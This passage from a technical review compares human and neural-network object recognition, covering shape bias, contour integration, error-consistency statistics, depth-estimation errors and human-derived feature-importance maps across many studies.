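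Recent results for models trained with text show no clear trend. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of the image–text matcher CLIP, all trained on about 2 billion captioned images. On cue-conflict images, two of the three had no significant preference for shape or texture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), the shape bias of chat systems that accept pictures didn't rise with the size of their language model, and OpenAI's GPT-4V had one of the lowest values. This result doesn't show whether shape bias changes with the size of the component that processes the image.

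### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original claim. They find three faults in the cue-conflict design. The "texture" also contains colour and pieces of outline; for example, parts of a chair remain recognisable in the chair texture. The texture covers the background too, so it takes up much more of the picture than the shape does. Human participants answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

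A more basic objection is that a cue-conflict image shows only which cue determines a network's answer when two disagree, and that may just be the more conspicuous one. It doesn't show how much the network depends on that cue in a normal photograph, where both agree. To measure this dependence, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained.

They used 50 photographs in each of 16 categories. They cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt overall shape. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges reduced texture, and converting the pictures to grey removed colour. Twenty people viewed each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from a list of words instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each observer's accuracy on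 the unaltered photographs.

| Observer | Parameters (millions) | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 25.6 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 25.6 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 30.0 | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT | 86.6 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
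| DeiT, another transformer | 86.6 | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP ViT | 86.6 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The 6 × 6 shuffle column is important because each tile keeps its fur, bark or metal, so a network that relied mainly on texture should still perform well. Instead, the ResNet-50 with basic training lost nearly three-quarters of its accuracy, far more than people did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape. The result is hard to reconcile with older reports, cited in the 2018 paper, that CNNs still recognise images with scrambled shapes. One possible reason is that shuffling the tiles creates false edges, which could cause errors even in a network that wasn't using the real ones.

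The table doesn't fully support the conclusion that CNNs aren't biased towards texture. When texture was weakened, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so this network depended on texture much more than people did. Comparing across columns is also risky. By the researchers' own measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape information. Shape may look more important partly because the researchers removed more of it.

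Comparisons within a column are safer and also informative about scale. The two ResNet-50s have the same design and number of parameters, but better training more than doubled the accuracy that remained after the 6 × 6 shuffle. The three transformers are also equal in size. CLIP came closest to people, which Burgert and colleagues attribute to its training on images with text, but DeiT was within three points of it in every column, so the advantage of text is small at best. Modern training may also have helped simply because its augmentations, such as blanking out parts of the picture, resemble the test.

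### What is left of the texture claim

Kim and colleagues also think the cue-conflict images are at fault, mainly because many are hard to make out. They asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in a sample. Agreement between participants, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures. Networks trained on ImageNet did badly too. With all 1,000 labels available, they gave the shape answer on 4% of the images and the texture answer on 21%. The usual scoring hides this because it includes only a few categories, so a label the network ranked low can still count as its choice.

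Their replacement shows shape and texture in separate images, using ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as brain coral. The score for each cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the right label in the network's full ranking, so a right label in second place scores 1/2. The new shape preference is the shape score divided by the sum of both scores. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.51, compared with 0.23 on the cue-conflict images, and all three OpenCLIP models had a clear preference for shape.

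This fixes the legibility problem but no longer sets shape against texture. A network that recognises an hourglass from its outline and coral from its surface might still rely on the surface when the two conflict. Kim and colleagues also validate their test partly by checking that it gives the results they expected from each training method, which is weak support if those expectations are in question.

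Ordinary ImageNet CNNs classify cue-conflict images by texture much more often than people do. This 2018 finding seems secure, as several groups have reproduced it. The explanation that CNNs by nature respond to texture and not shape has not held up. Changing the training images can reverse the preference, the networks contain shape information, and on normal photographs they depend heavily on small pieces of outline. The remaining difference is that older CNNs do much worse than people when those pieces are out of place.

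### Shape bias and the joining of contours

A network could score close to 96% on cue-conflict images and still process shape quite differently from people. In their 2021 comparison, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks with stronger adversarial training had a higher shape bias, and the most strongly trained exceeded nearly all other models. But rotating an image by 90 degrees cut these networks' accuracy by 50%, and they were more sensitive than ordinary networks to random noise and similar damage. Kim and colleagues found that adversarial training did not improve recognition of either shape or texture on their own images.

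People can also join separate pieces of an outline into a whole, which vision scientists call contour integration. This helps when a branch or a lamp post hides part of an object. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in 50 people and 1,038 models, the largest comparison of its kind.

The experiment used photographs of everyday objects in 12 categories, with each object's outline replaced by separate marks at nine densities, from 12% to 100% of the maximum. Half of the participants saw short strokes that followed the direction of the outline, and the other half saw round spots, which show where the outline runs but not its direction. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds. With 35% of the marks, people still identified the category correctly about half the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing.

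Most networks that had to use their existing ImageNet labels scored close to chance. To give the networks a better chance, the researchers trained a new final stage for each one on 120 fragmented pictures. The networks then did about as well as people on the sparsest pictures, but they improved much less than people did as marks were added, and on average they stayed below the human level even with all the marks present. Nearly all of them recognized complete line drawings easily, so their difficulty came from the gaps between the marks.

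Performance rose with scale. Its correlation with the number of training images was 0.814, or about two-thirds of the variation between models. Its correlation with computation per image, a rough stand-in for model size, was 0.334, or about a tenth of the variation. Architecture made little difference on average. Only models trained on around 5 billion images began to approach human performance.

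This is strong evidence that more data goes with a more human-like ability, but the correlation probably overstates the effect among the models relevant here. The researchers trained 514 of the networks themselves, some on only a few hundred pictures, and a network with so little training does badly on visual tasks in general. As in other collections of published models, those trained on more data also tend to be larger, and the largest data sets tend to consist of captioned images.

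They also compared performance on strokes and spots. An observer who joins marks into contours should do better with strokes, because strokes indicate where the line goes next. People did much better with strokes. The networks' advantage was smaller on average, but it grew with the size of the training set (a correlation of 0.594). So networks trained on more data scored higher and also gained more from the information that helps people.

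The ResNet-50 trained on painted textures had barely half the human advantage for strokes, despite its high shape bias. Learning to ignore texture evidently doesn't teach a network to join up an outline. The researchers then tried the reverse by training small ResNets on ordinary photographs together with fragmented versions of them. These networks had a higher shape bias than the one trained on paintings, but the training made them slightly worse at recognising full-colour pictures.

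Lonnqvist and colleagues take this as a sign that contour integration leads to shape bias. But the networks also gained shape bias when the added pictures contained only spots, which have no direction to follow. A simpler explanation is that any large set of training pictures without surface texture will raise shape bias, whether or not the network learns to join contours.

Among the models that got no extra training on fragments, only GPT-4o had accuracy almost indistinguishable from people's. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size or training data, so it can't be placed on either of the two scaling curves.

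## Whether people and networks miss the same images

GPT-4o recognised fragmented outlines about as accurately as people did, but this does not show whether it failed on the same pictures. Observers that rely on different cues, such as outline and fur, can be equally accurate and still miss different images, so researchers also compare their answers image by image.

Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) made this comparison in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. In over a million trials, people and macaque monkeys briefly saw one of 2,400 images and then chose which of two objects it had shown. Averaged over all the images of each object, the networks tended to confuse the same objects as people and monkeys did. But for a given object, the networks did not predict which images people and monkeys found hard. Some objects look alike to almost any observer, so agreement about objects is weak evidence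 of how an observer recognises them.

### Agreement beyond chance

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, object that the 2018 analysis pooled many participants' answers before comparing them with a network's. To compare one observer with another on the same images, they adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic social scientists use to measure how far two people agree when they answer the same questionnaire.

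The calculation records only whether each answer was right or wrong. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of images that both observers got right or both got wrong. Two accurate observers will agree often even if their errors have nothing to do with each other, so the next step is to work out how much agreement to expect by chance. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, both are right with probability p₁p₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂):

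c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Kappa, or error consistency, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 images right, a network gets 90 right, and they agree on 80, meaning both are right or both are wrong. By chance they would agree on 74 images (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. A kappa of 0 means the errors overlap as much as chance predicts, a negative value means they overlap less, and 1 means the person and the network miss exactly the same images.

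In this example, however, kappa could never reach 1. The network gets ten more images right than the person does, so they must disagree on at least ten. In general:

highest c_obs = 1 − |p₁ − p₂|

Here the person and the network can agree on at most 90% of the images, so kappa can be at most 0.62. It reaches that value only if the person also missed every image the network misses. This maximum falls quickly if the network improves while the person stays at 80% accuracy.

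| Network's accuracy | Expected agreement | Highest possible agreement | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 74% | 90% | 0.62 |
| 95% | 77% | 85% | 0.35 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 81% | 0.08 |

A network that becomes more accurate than people can therefore lose error consistency just by making fewer mistakes, even if people also make all of its remaining mistakes. If it makes no mistakes, kappa is zero. This affects nearly all the results below and is important for judging whether better networks become less like people.

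Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa by imagining that one observer copies some share of the other's results, right or wrong, and answers the remaining images independently. If both are equally accurate, kappa equals the share copied, so copying a third of the results would give a kappa of 0.33. If their accuracies differ, kappa also depends on the size of the difference. Klein and colleagues recommend using images that people get right half the time, because kappa then equals the copied share whatever the network's accuracy. This makes kappa easier to interpret but doesn't remove its ceiling. A network that is right 90% of the time can copy at most a fifth of the results of a person who is right half the time.

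A high kappa doesn't prove that two observers work the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compare this with two sorting programs, quicksort and mergesort, which go through different steps but always return the same list. A low kappa is better evidence that the observers work differently, provided the ceiling isn't what makes it low.

### Near-zero agreement in the first tests

The 2020 study compared people with 16 CNNs trained on ImageNet. It reused ten people's answers to the 1,280 cue-conflict images, 160 line drawings and 160 silhouettes. Two other people had labelled ordinary ImageNet photographs.

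On the cue-conflict images, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person. AlexNet, the oldest network, was slightly higher at 0.080, and CORnet-S, modelled on the primate visual system, got 0.066. But CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.711 with each other. The highest value in the study, 0.793, was between two CNNs of different families, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs probably all use much the same strategy, and that it differs from the human one.

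The low kappas between people and networks are weaker evidence than they seem that the two miss different images, because such large gaps in accuracy limit how high kappa can be. An answer to a cue-conflict image counted as right only if it named the shape. People were right 77.5% of the time on average and ResNet-50 only 18%, which limits kappa to about 0.12, and ResNet-50 reached more than half of that. On the line drawings, people averaged 87% and ResNet-50 got 14%, so the maximum was about 0.05 and a kappa close to zero was almost inevitable. These two tests mostly confirm that the CNNs were bad at naming shapes. Networks trained on painted textures were better at it, and their kappa rose from 0.068 to 0.195 as shape bias rose from 21% to 81%.

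The finding that the CNNs agree with each other is more reliable, because their accuracies were similar and the ceiling was high. Their strong agreement despite different designs suggests that a CNN's design has little influence on which images it misses.

The study also tested whether more accurate networks made more human-like errors. ImageNet accuracy explained almost none of the variation in kappa on cue-conflict images (0.1%) or line drawings (0.3%). It explained more on silhouettes (25%), where kappa rose with accuracy, and on ordinary photographs (21%), where kappa fell as accuracy rose. The photographs are the fairest of the four tests because people and networks were both right about 96% of the time, and the fall in kappa fits Serre's claim. But that result comes from two participants who, like the networks, made few errors.

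### Seventeen kinds of altered image

In the 2021 study that also measured shape bias, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with far more data and a wider range of models. They collected 85,120 trials from 90 people, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise mask, and chose one of 16 categories. Five of the 17 image sets used a single alteration: sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and photographs redone in the style of a painting. The other twelve covered changes such as noise, blur, low contrast, false colour and rotation, most of them at several strengths.

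The 52 models included 24 standard CNNs, eight self-supervised models (which learn from images without labels), five models with adversarial training and five vision transformers. Others were conventional networks trained on much larger data sets, and one was CLIP, which matches images with text. The training sets ranged from about 1 million to almost 1 billion images.

Two of the best models, a large vision transformer trained on 14 million images and a CNN called Noisy Student trained on 300 million, had higher average accuracy than people across the 17 sets of altered images. More training data improved accuracy more than any change of architecture or training method. For example, standard CNNs trained on 14 million images or more did better than a small vision transformer trained on 1 million.

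Error consistency improved much less. People's errors still matched other people's more closely than any model's did, and most models' errors still closely matched one another's, whether or not the models were trained with labels. The exceptions were mostly models trained on a lot of data. On sketches, CLIP (trained on 400 million images) and two CNNs trained on 940 million were the first models whose errors matched people's better than those of standard networks.

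Noisy Student shows that a large training set isn't enough to make a model's errors match people's. It was the most accurate of all 52 models on the altered images but among the ten least consistent with people. Model size didn't help either in a family of six CNNs trained on the same 14 million images, where the smallest had a slightly higher kappa than the largest.

On five image sets that Geirhos and colleagues called "promising" (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs), more accurate models also made more human-like errors, and the relationship was almost perfect. On the other twelve, which they called "disappointing", more accurate models were no more consistent with people.

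The ceiling on kappa probably explains part of this contrast. People were more accurate than the models on the five promising sets, so improving a model there brought it closer to human accuracy and raised its ceiling. On the twelve disappointing sets, the models had already overtaken people, so further improvement widened the gap and lowered the ceiling. The groups would therefore probably differ somewhat even if all the models recognised objects in the same way. But the ceiling can't explain everything, because CLIP and the two CNNs trained on 940 million images agreed with people more than with standard networks, and it is hard to see how greater accuracy alone would cause that.

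Geirhos and colleagues suggest that models agree with each other because they learn from the same pictures. A training set contains shortcuts, incidental cues that predict the label, and networks trained on the same set may all learn the same ones. If so, two copies of one network trained on different pictures should agree less than two different networks trained on the same pictures, and the researchers found evidence of this. Shared shortcuts would also explain why changing the data affected consistency more than changing the design.

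The researchers also investigated what makes CLIP unusual. To test whether better labels were the reason, they used CLIP to relabel all the ImageNet photographs and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but the network became no more robust. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's image–text method also did badly on the altered images. The advantage seems to require combining that method with a transformer.

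### Which rankings survive

The 2021 study gave no margins of error for individual models' kappa values. Klein and colleagues, who include three researchers from the earlier studies, calculated these margins by bootstrapping. They drew many new samples from the recorded trials, each the same size as the original set and with repeats allowed, and recalculated kappa for each sample. The spread of the results shows how much kappa depends on the particular images in the test.

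The precision of kappa depends a lot on the number of trials. In simulations with 400 trials, the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.5 was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and models in the 2021 data. Each condition in that study had between 160 and 640 images. Averaging over many conditions narrows the interval, but when Klein and colleagues repeated the calculation 10,000 times, the intervals of neighbouring models in the ranking always overlapped.

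The main finding holds, because people clearly agree with each other more than models agree with them. The broad order of the models is also fairly stable. The rankings from the resampled data had an average correlation of 0.88 with the published one, where 1 means an identical order. Claims based on small differences, such as the one between the smallest and largest of the six CNNs trained on 14 million images, don't hold. The reanalysis doesn't rule out a trend with training set size, since many small, uncertain differences can together produce a reliable slope.

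The problem extends to Brain-Score, because it uses the same human data. A version of CLIP again came first for error consistency, but any of the top ten models could have been second. These intervals are estimates, because Brain-Score doesn't store the models' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues had to simulate them.

For future experiments, they suggest at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, and never above 90%. They also recommend that people get half the images right, which is hard to reconcile with the 75% target. The higher figure is presumably a compromise, because people lose motivation when a task is too hard.

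### Networks that are more accurate than people

By 2025, many models had been trained on the kinds of distortion used in earlier tests. Their training data came from huge collections of web images, such as LAION, which contain many blurred, noisy and badly compressed photographs. A high score on blurred test images may therefore only mean that the model was trained on blurred images.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six image alterations that are unlikely to occur on the web, each at five strengths. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures with matching colours. Another redraws it in bent vertical lines, and a third shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates its colours. The other three brighten and darken alternate squares, cover the picture with geometric shapes, or cover it with stickers cut from other photographs. Nineteen people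 each labelled 600 images, viewing each for 2.5 seconds and choosing from 16 categories. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the five strengths for people and three of the models. EVA-G is a large vision transformer.

| Alteration | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 28.0 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 45.4 | 18.8 |
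| Shifted strips | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 20.8 |
| Light and dark squares | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 80.1 | 23.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 7.0 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 19.9 |

EVA-G beat the best human score overall, and GPT-4o beat the average human score. Almost all of EVA-G's advantage came from the last three alterations. On the first three, which break up the whole picture, the best people scored slightly higher than EVA-G.

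The shapes and stickers test occlusion, the covering of one object by others. EVA-G did much better than people on these images, which is surprising because people are usually good at recognising half-hidden objects. These objects were more than half hidden, though. The shapes covered 62% of the object at the mildest strength and 93% at the strongest, and the stickers covered 66% to 92%. Li and colleagues suspect that some networks recognise the scene from the visible bits of background. If so, those networks would fail when the object appeared somewhere unusual.

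Another experiment supports the idea that the pictures contain information that people don't use. The researchers further trained a large CLIP-based transformer on images with the same six alterations. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on the mosaics and from 25% to 67% on the stickers, well above the best person's. They assume that it reached this accuracy partly by using cues that people would not use.

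Li and colleagues also calculated kappa between people and 58 models. They report a range of 0.15 to 0.45 in one place and 0 to 0.4 in another, and note that it is similar to the range for older models. They conclude that models have become much more accurate without becoming more human-like, and that better performance may now mean less human-like vision.

The accuracy result is convincing, but the kappa figures don't really support a conclusion about change over time. Each image had only one human answer, so there is no human–human figure to compare with the models'. Li and colleagues also appear to have computed kappa over all the answers together, and combining easy and hard images can inflate it. If a person and a network both get 95% of the mildly altered images right and 15% of the severely altered ones, and their errors are independent within each group, kappa is zero for each group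 but 0.65 for the two together, because both observers do well on the easy images and badly on the hard ones. The 2021 study calculated kappa separately for each strength of alteration and then averaged, so its values aren't comparable with these.

### Sorting the images by human difficulty

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, deal with this problem by grouping images according to how hard people find them. They reanalysed the human answers from 2021. For each alteration at each strength, they measured how far human accuracy fell below its level on unaltered images:

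Δ = (mean score on altered images − mean score on unaltered images) / standard deviation on unaltered images

The score is the logit of accuracy, ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. It puts very different alterations on one scale, so a certain amount of blur can count as equal in difficulty to a filter that leaves only fine detail.

A statistical procedure then divided the conditions into four groups, from images about as easy as normal photographs to images on which people did no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues left the hardest group out of the comparison with models, since agreement means little when people can't tell what the picture shows. They also added a stricter measure, misclassification agreement, which counts how often two observers give the same wrong label when both are wrong.

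Among people, both kinds of agreement declined as the images became harder. When images were mildly altered, people tended to miss the same ones and often gave the same wrong answer, presumably because those images suggested it. When images were severely altered, errors varied more from person to person.

The ranking of the models changed with difficulty. Each model's score was the average of its kappa and misclassification agreement with people, divided by the same average between people. CNNs scored higher than vision transformers on mildly altered images but lower on severely altered ones. Only the models trained with text, mainly versions of CLIP, scored near the top on both. No model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other.

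Xu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the features the models use. CNNs may depend on fine texture, which survives mild damage but not severe damage, while transformers may make better use of what is left. But differences in accuracy would produce a similar reversal, because a gap in accuracy between a model and people lowers the highest kappa the model can reach. Transformers are often more accurate than people on mildly altered images, and CNNs are far less accurate than people on severely altered ones. Dividing by the agreement between people doesn't correct for this, because the divisor is the same for every model. The stricter measure gives Xu and colleagues' explanation some independent support, since the wrong labels that CNNs gave for severely altered images hardly ever matched people's.

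The study's comparison between architectures is also weak because it lists EfficientNet, a CNN, among the transformers and doesn't control for training data. The study does show fairly clearly that the same model can rank near the top or the bottom on a single average, depending on the mix of easy and hard images. A trend in alignment across generations of models could change direction for the same reason.

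### Errors in judging distance

The ceiling on kappa comes from scoring each answer only as right or wrong. In *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, Kubota and Fukiage (2025) avoid it by studying depth estimation, where errors have a size and a direction. They compared people with 69 networks that estimate the distance from the camera to each point in a photograph.

They used 652 outdoor driving scenes and 654 indoor scenes for which sensors had measured the true distances. They chose 16 points in each scene, and about 18 people judged how far away each point was. People make systematic errors in this task. For example, they usually judge distant things to be closer than they are.

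The researchers first rescaled each set of estimates to fit the true distances as well as possible, so that an observer who judged everything to be 20% too far away would not lose by it. Then they asked whether a network overestimated distance at the same points as people did. They measured this with a partial correlation, which removes the similarity that arises because both sets of estimates follow the true distances. In its standard form, it is:

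r = (r_hm − r_hd · r_md) / √((1 − r_hd²)(1 − r_md²))

Here r_hm is the correlation between human and model estimates, and r_hd and r_md are the correlations of the human and model estimates, respectively, with the true distance. The result doesn't depend on how large the errors are, so a very accurate network could still get a high score if its few small errors followed the human pattern.

Different people tended to make the same errors. When the researchers split the participants at random into two halves, the error patterns of the halves correlated at 0.94 for the outdoor scenes and 0.96 for the indoor ones, after a standard correction for the smaller groups. Most networks' error patterns also correlated positively with those of people, even though the networks had not been trained on human judgments. All the networks' correlations were well below those between the two halves.

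The networks most similar to people had intermediate accuracy. The most accurate networks made errors similar to each other's, despite differences in architecture and training, but these errors differed from people's. Greater accuracy doesn't automatically lower the similarity score here, so this is stronger evidence than most object recognition results that the most accurate networks can become less like human vision.

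There are two reasons for caution. As a network's errors shrink, faults in the sensor measurements make up more of the remaining error, and networks trained on the same kind of measurements could share those faults. The pattern also didn't carry over between outdoor and indoor scenes. A network's similarity to people outdoors only weakly predicted its similarity indoors (a correlation of 0.28), and its accuracy on one type of scene was a poor predictor of its similarity to people on the other. Kubota and Fukiage conclude that a network's resemblance to people depends on the scenes and isn't a single property.

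### Working with a system that makes different errors

Low consistency makes a network harder for a person to supervise. In the example with 100 images, five of the network's ten errors are on images the person also gets wrong, and the other five are on images the person gets right. If the person checks only the images that look difficult, they won't notice half of the network's errors. With the highest possible kappa, all ten errors would be on images the person also finds hard.

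On the other hand, errors that don't overlap can be corrected. In the same example, at least one of the two is right on 95 images, compared with 90 for the network alone. With the highest possible kappa, that number would be 90, so the person would add nothing. A second network usually helps less than a person, because networks tend to make the same errors. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann made this point about combining several CNNs.

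When the person and the network disagree, as they do on 20 images in this example, it is hard to know which to believe. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, developed a method that weights the answers of a person and a network by how confident each is. They tested it on a difficult image classification task with several CNNs. Combining a person with a network gave better results than combining two people or two networks, even when one partner was somewhat less accurate. The difference in accuracy must not be too large, but the less correlated their confidence is, the further ahead the network can be before the person's answers stop improving the result.

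## Which parts of an image people and networks rely on

If a person and a network make different mistakes, they are probably using different information, but a record of right and wrong answers doesn't include what that information is. Thomas Serre's group has studied this using feature importance maps, which mark how much each part of a photograph contributes to recognising the object in it. The group found that the most accurate networks' maps resemble people's maps less than moderately accurate networks' maps do.

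### Two games for mapping what people use

Eye tracking may reveal little about which parts of an image people use for recognition, because researchers usually record eye movements while people look at pictures without a task. The step-by-step cropping that Funke and colleagues re-examined is more precise, but Serre says the 10,000 or so trials it would need for each image were too many for his group to run.

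Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017), in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, used a game called Clicktionary. One player, the teacher, saw a photograph, and the other, the student, saw a blank screen. The teacher dragged the mouse across the photograph to uncover small squares of it, and the student typed guesses. The fewer squares a pair needed, the better its score. Once the teacher had begun, squares kept appearing under the cursor until the student guessed correctly, so the best strategy was to start with the most informative part.

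A pixel's importance is the average number of times pairs uncovered it. Sixty people played in two rounds, each with 100 ImageNet photographs. The researchers randomly split each round's players in half and made an importance map from each half. The two maps correlated at 0.88 on average in the first round and 0.79 in the second, so players largely agreed on which parts of the images mattered.

Pairing players was too slow for collecting many maps, so Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, replaced the student with a network and called the new game ClickMe. The player saw the object's name above a photograph and had seven seconds to uncover enough of the photograph for the network to recognise the object. Over about eight months, 1,235 people made 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs, or two to three per photograph. They mostly marked the faces of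 animals and the fronts and wheels of vehicles. Two players' maps of the same photograph correlated at 0.58 on average, versus 0.18 for maps of different photographs.

Linsley and colleagues found little sign that players learned what helps a network rather than what helps a person. The 200 most frequent players got the network to answer correctly in 53.64% of the first half of their rounds and 53.61% of the second half. On ten photographs that appeared in both games, the maps from the two games correlated at 0.59.

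They also tested whether people can recognise objects from such regions. 120 people had 550 milliseconds to say whether a partly hidden photograph showed an animal. Half saw regions chosen from ClickMe maps, and the other half saw regions chosen from saliency maps, which record what draws people's attention when they have no task. The ClickMe group reached its best performance with only 6% of the pixels visible, while the saliency group needed the whole image. The clicked regions are therefore enough for people to recognise the object, but people may also use other regions when they can see everything.

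### How researchers map what a network uses

For a network, researchers can calculate a map directly. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed very slightly:

mᵢ = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

Here x is the photograph, xᵢ is one of its pixel values, and f(x) is the network's score for the correct label. An adversarial attack begins with almost the same calculation, so the map also shows where small changes to the photograph most easily affect the network's output.

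To compare this map with a human one, the researchers rank the pixels in each map from most to least important and correlate the two rankings. They average the result over many photographs and divide it by the average correlation between maps from two random halves of the human players:

alignment = ρ(human, network) / ρ(human, human)

The divisor is a noise ceiling, the score a network would get if it agreed with people as well as one half of the players agreed with the other. It was 0.66 for the ClickMe maps in the comparison below, so a network whose maps correlated with people's at 0.33 would have an alignment of 50%. The divisor is the same for every network, so it affects the percentages but not the networks' ranking.

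### The comparison of 84 networks

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared the parts of an image that people rely on with those that 84 networks rely on. Fifty of the networks were CNNs trained only on ImageNet, and ten were vision transformers. The others included networks trained on extra data, trained without labels, or trained to withstand noise and adversarial attacks.

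The best-aligned network, a CNN called DenseNet121, reached 38% of the human ceiling. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt had the highest ImageNet accuracy (85.8%) but an alignment of only 22%. BagNet33, a CNN that can use only small patches of the image, had the same alignment with an accuracy of 63%. Converted back to plain correlations, 38% and 22% are about 0.25 and 0.15, so even the best network's maps were only weakly related to people's.

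Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so the researchers tested how well a map that ignores the individual photograph would match the human maps. They averaged all the human maps into one, which mostly marks the centre of the image, and scored it against the human map for each photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than this average map.

This result looks bad for the networks, but it also casts doubt on the gradient maps. A network that labels most photographs correctly presumably gets much of its information from the object. If its map predicts the clicks less well than a fixed blob in the centre does, the map may be partly noise.

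Fel and colleagues partly address this. They shrank the maps by factors of 4 and 16, which averages out fine speckle, and the decline remained. It also appeared on the 200 Clicktionary photographs, for which the human maps are more reliable.

The paper's graphs make the decline look more regular than it is. They highlight the Pareto frontier, which consists of the networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and alignment. Such a frontier always slopes downwards, because a network is excluded if a more accurate one is also better aligned. The slope is therefore no evidence of a trade-off. Better evidence is that the most accurate networks, such as ConvNeXt, fall so far below DenseNet121 in alignment.

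### Recognition from the important parts

Two observers could agree on which parts of an image matter and still use them differently. Fel and colleagues tested this with 199 people and the 200 Clicktionary photographs, half of which showed animals. They converted the photographs to greyscale and revealed between 1% and 100% of the important pixels, starting with the most important, against scrambled noise. People had 550 milliseconds to decide whether the photograph showed an animal (the appendix gives 650). A network's answer counted as "animal" if its top ImageNet label was an animal.

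The researchers expressed each observer's accuracy as a share of its accuracy on the intact photographs and plotted it against the amount revealed. A network's score depends on how closely its curve follows the human one:

score = −log( average of (hₖ − nₖ)² )

Here hₖ and nₖ are the human and network values when the image is revealed to level k. Again, more accurate networks tended to match people less well. The ViT, for example, needed to see more of the image than people did to reach the same relative accuracy.

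BagNet33 came closest to the human curve, but it is very unlikely to recognise objects the way people do. It cannot relate distant parts of an image, whereas Lonnqvist and colleagues found that people readily join separate marks into an outline. This makes the measure hard to interpret as a test of human-like vision. The curves are also averages over all the photographs, so a network could match the human curve while failing on different images from people.

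The three tests are also less alike than their shared trend suggests. Among ordinary networks, alignment on ClickMe correlated with alignment on Clicktionary at 0.77 and with alignment on the timed test at 0.51. But alignment on Clicktionary and on the timed test correlated at only 0.21, which was not statistically significant, even though both tests used the same photographs and human maps. So a network whose maps marked the regions people had chosen was not reliably better at matching how people used those regions.

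### The peak in the 2025 analysis

In their 2025 paper, Linsley and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger and newer set of networks. Alignment with the ClickMe maps rose with accuracy and then fell. A ResNet-50 with adversarial training aligned best, capturing about half of the variation in the human maps. The researchers describe the drop beyond this peak as steep, and report that the more accurate networks had begun to rely on background textures and other features that people don't use.

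In any collection of networks, those more accurate than the best-aligned one are by definition less aligned. Lower alignment scores after the peak are therefore unsurprising, and the case for a decline depends on how far and how consistently the scores fall.

The position of the peak is also somewhat suspicious, because a gradient map measures the response to the kind of small pixel changes that adversarial training guards against. The training could therefore alter the map directly, without making the network rely on more human-like parts of the picture. Networks with strong adversarial training did badly on rotated images despite their high shape bias, which gives some reason to suspect this. The best network in 2022 was a different network, DenseNet121, but the later study included other networks and smoothed the gradients, and either change could explain the difference.

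Linsley and colleagues then split the collection at the peak and ran the same analysis of variance as for the neuron recordings. Training data and training method were significantly related to alignment with the human maps among the less accurate networks, but not among the more accurate ones.

The researchers think this reflects a fundamental shift in how networks are optimised. Like the neuron recordings, the result does not support the idea that scale causes the decline, though the test may have missed an effect.

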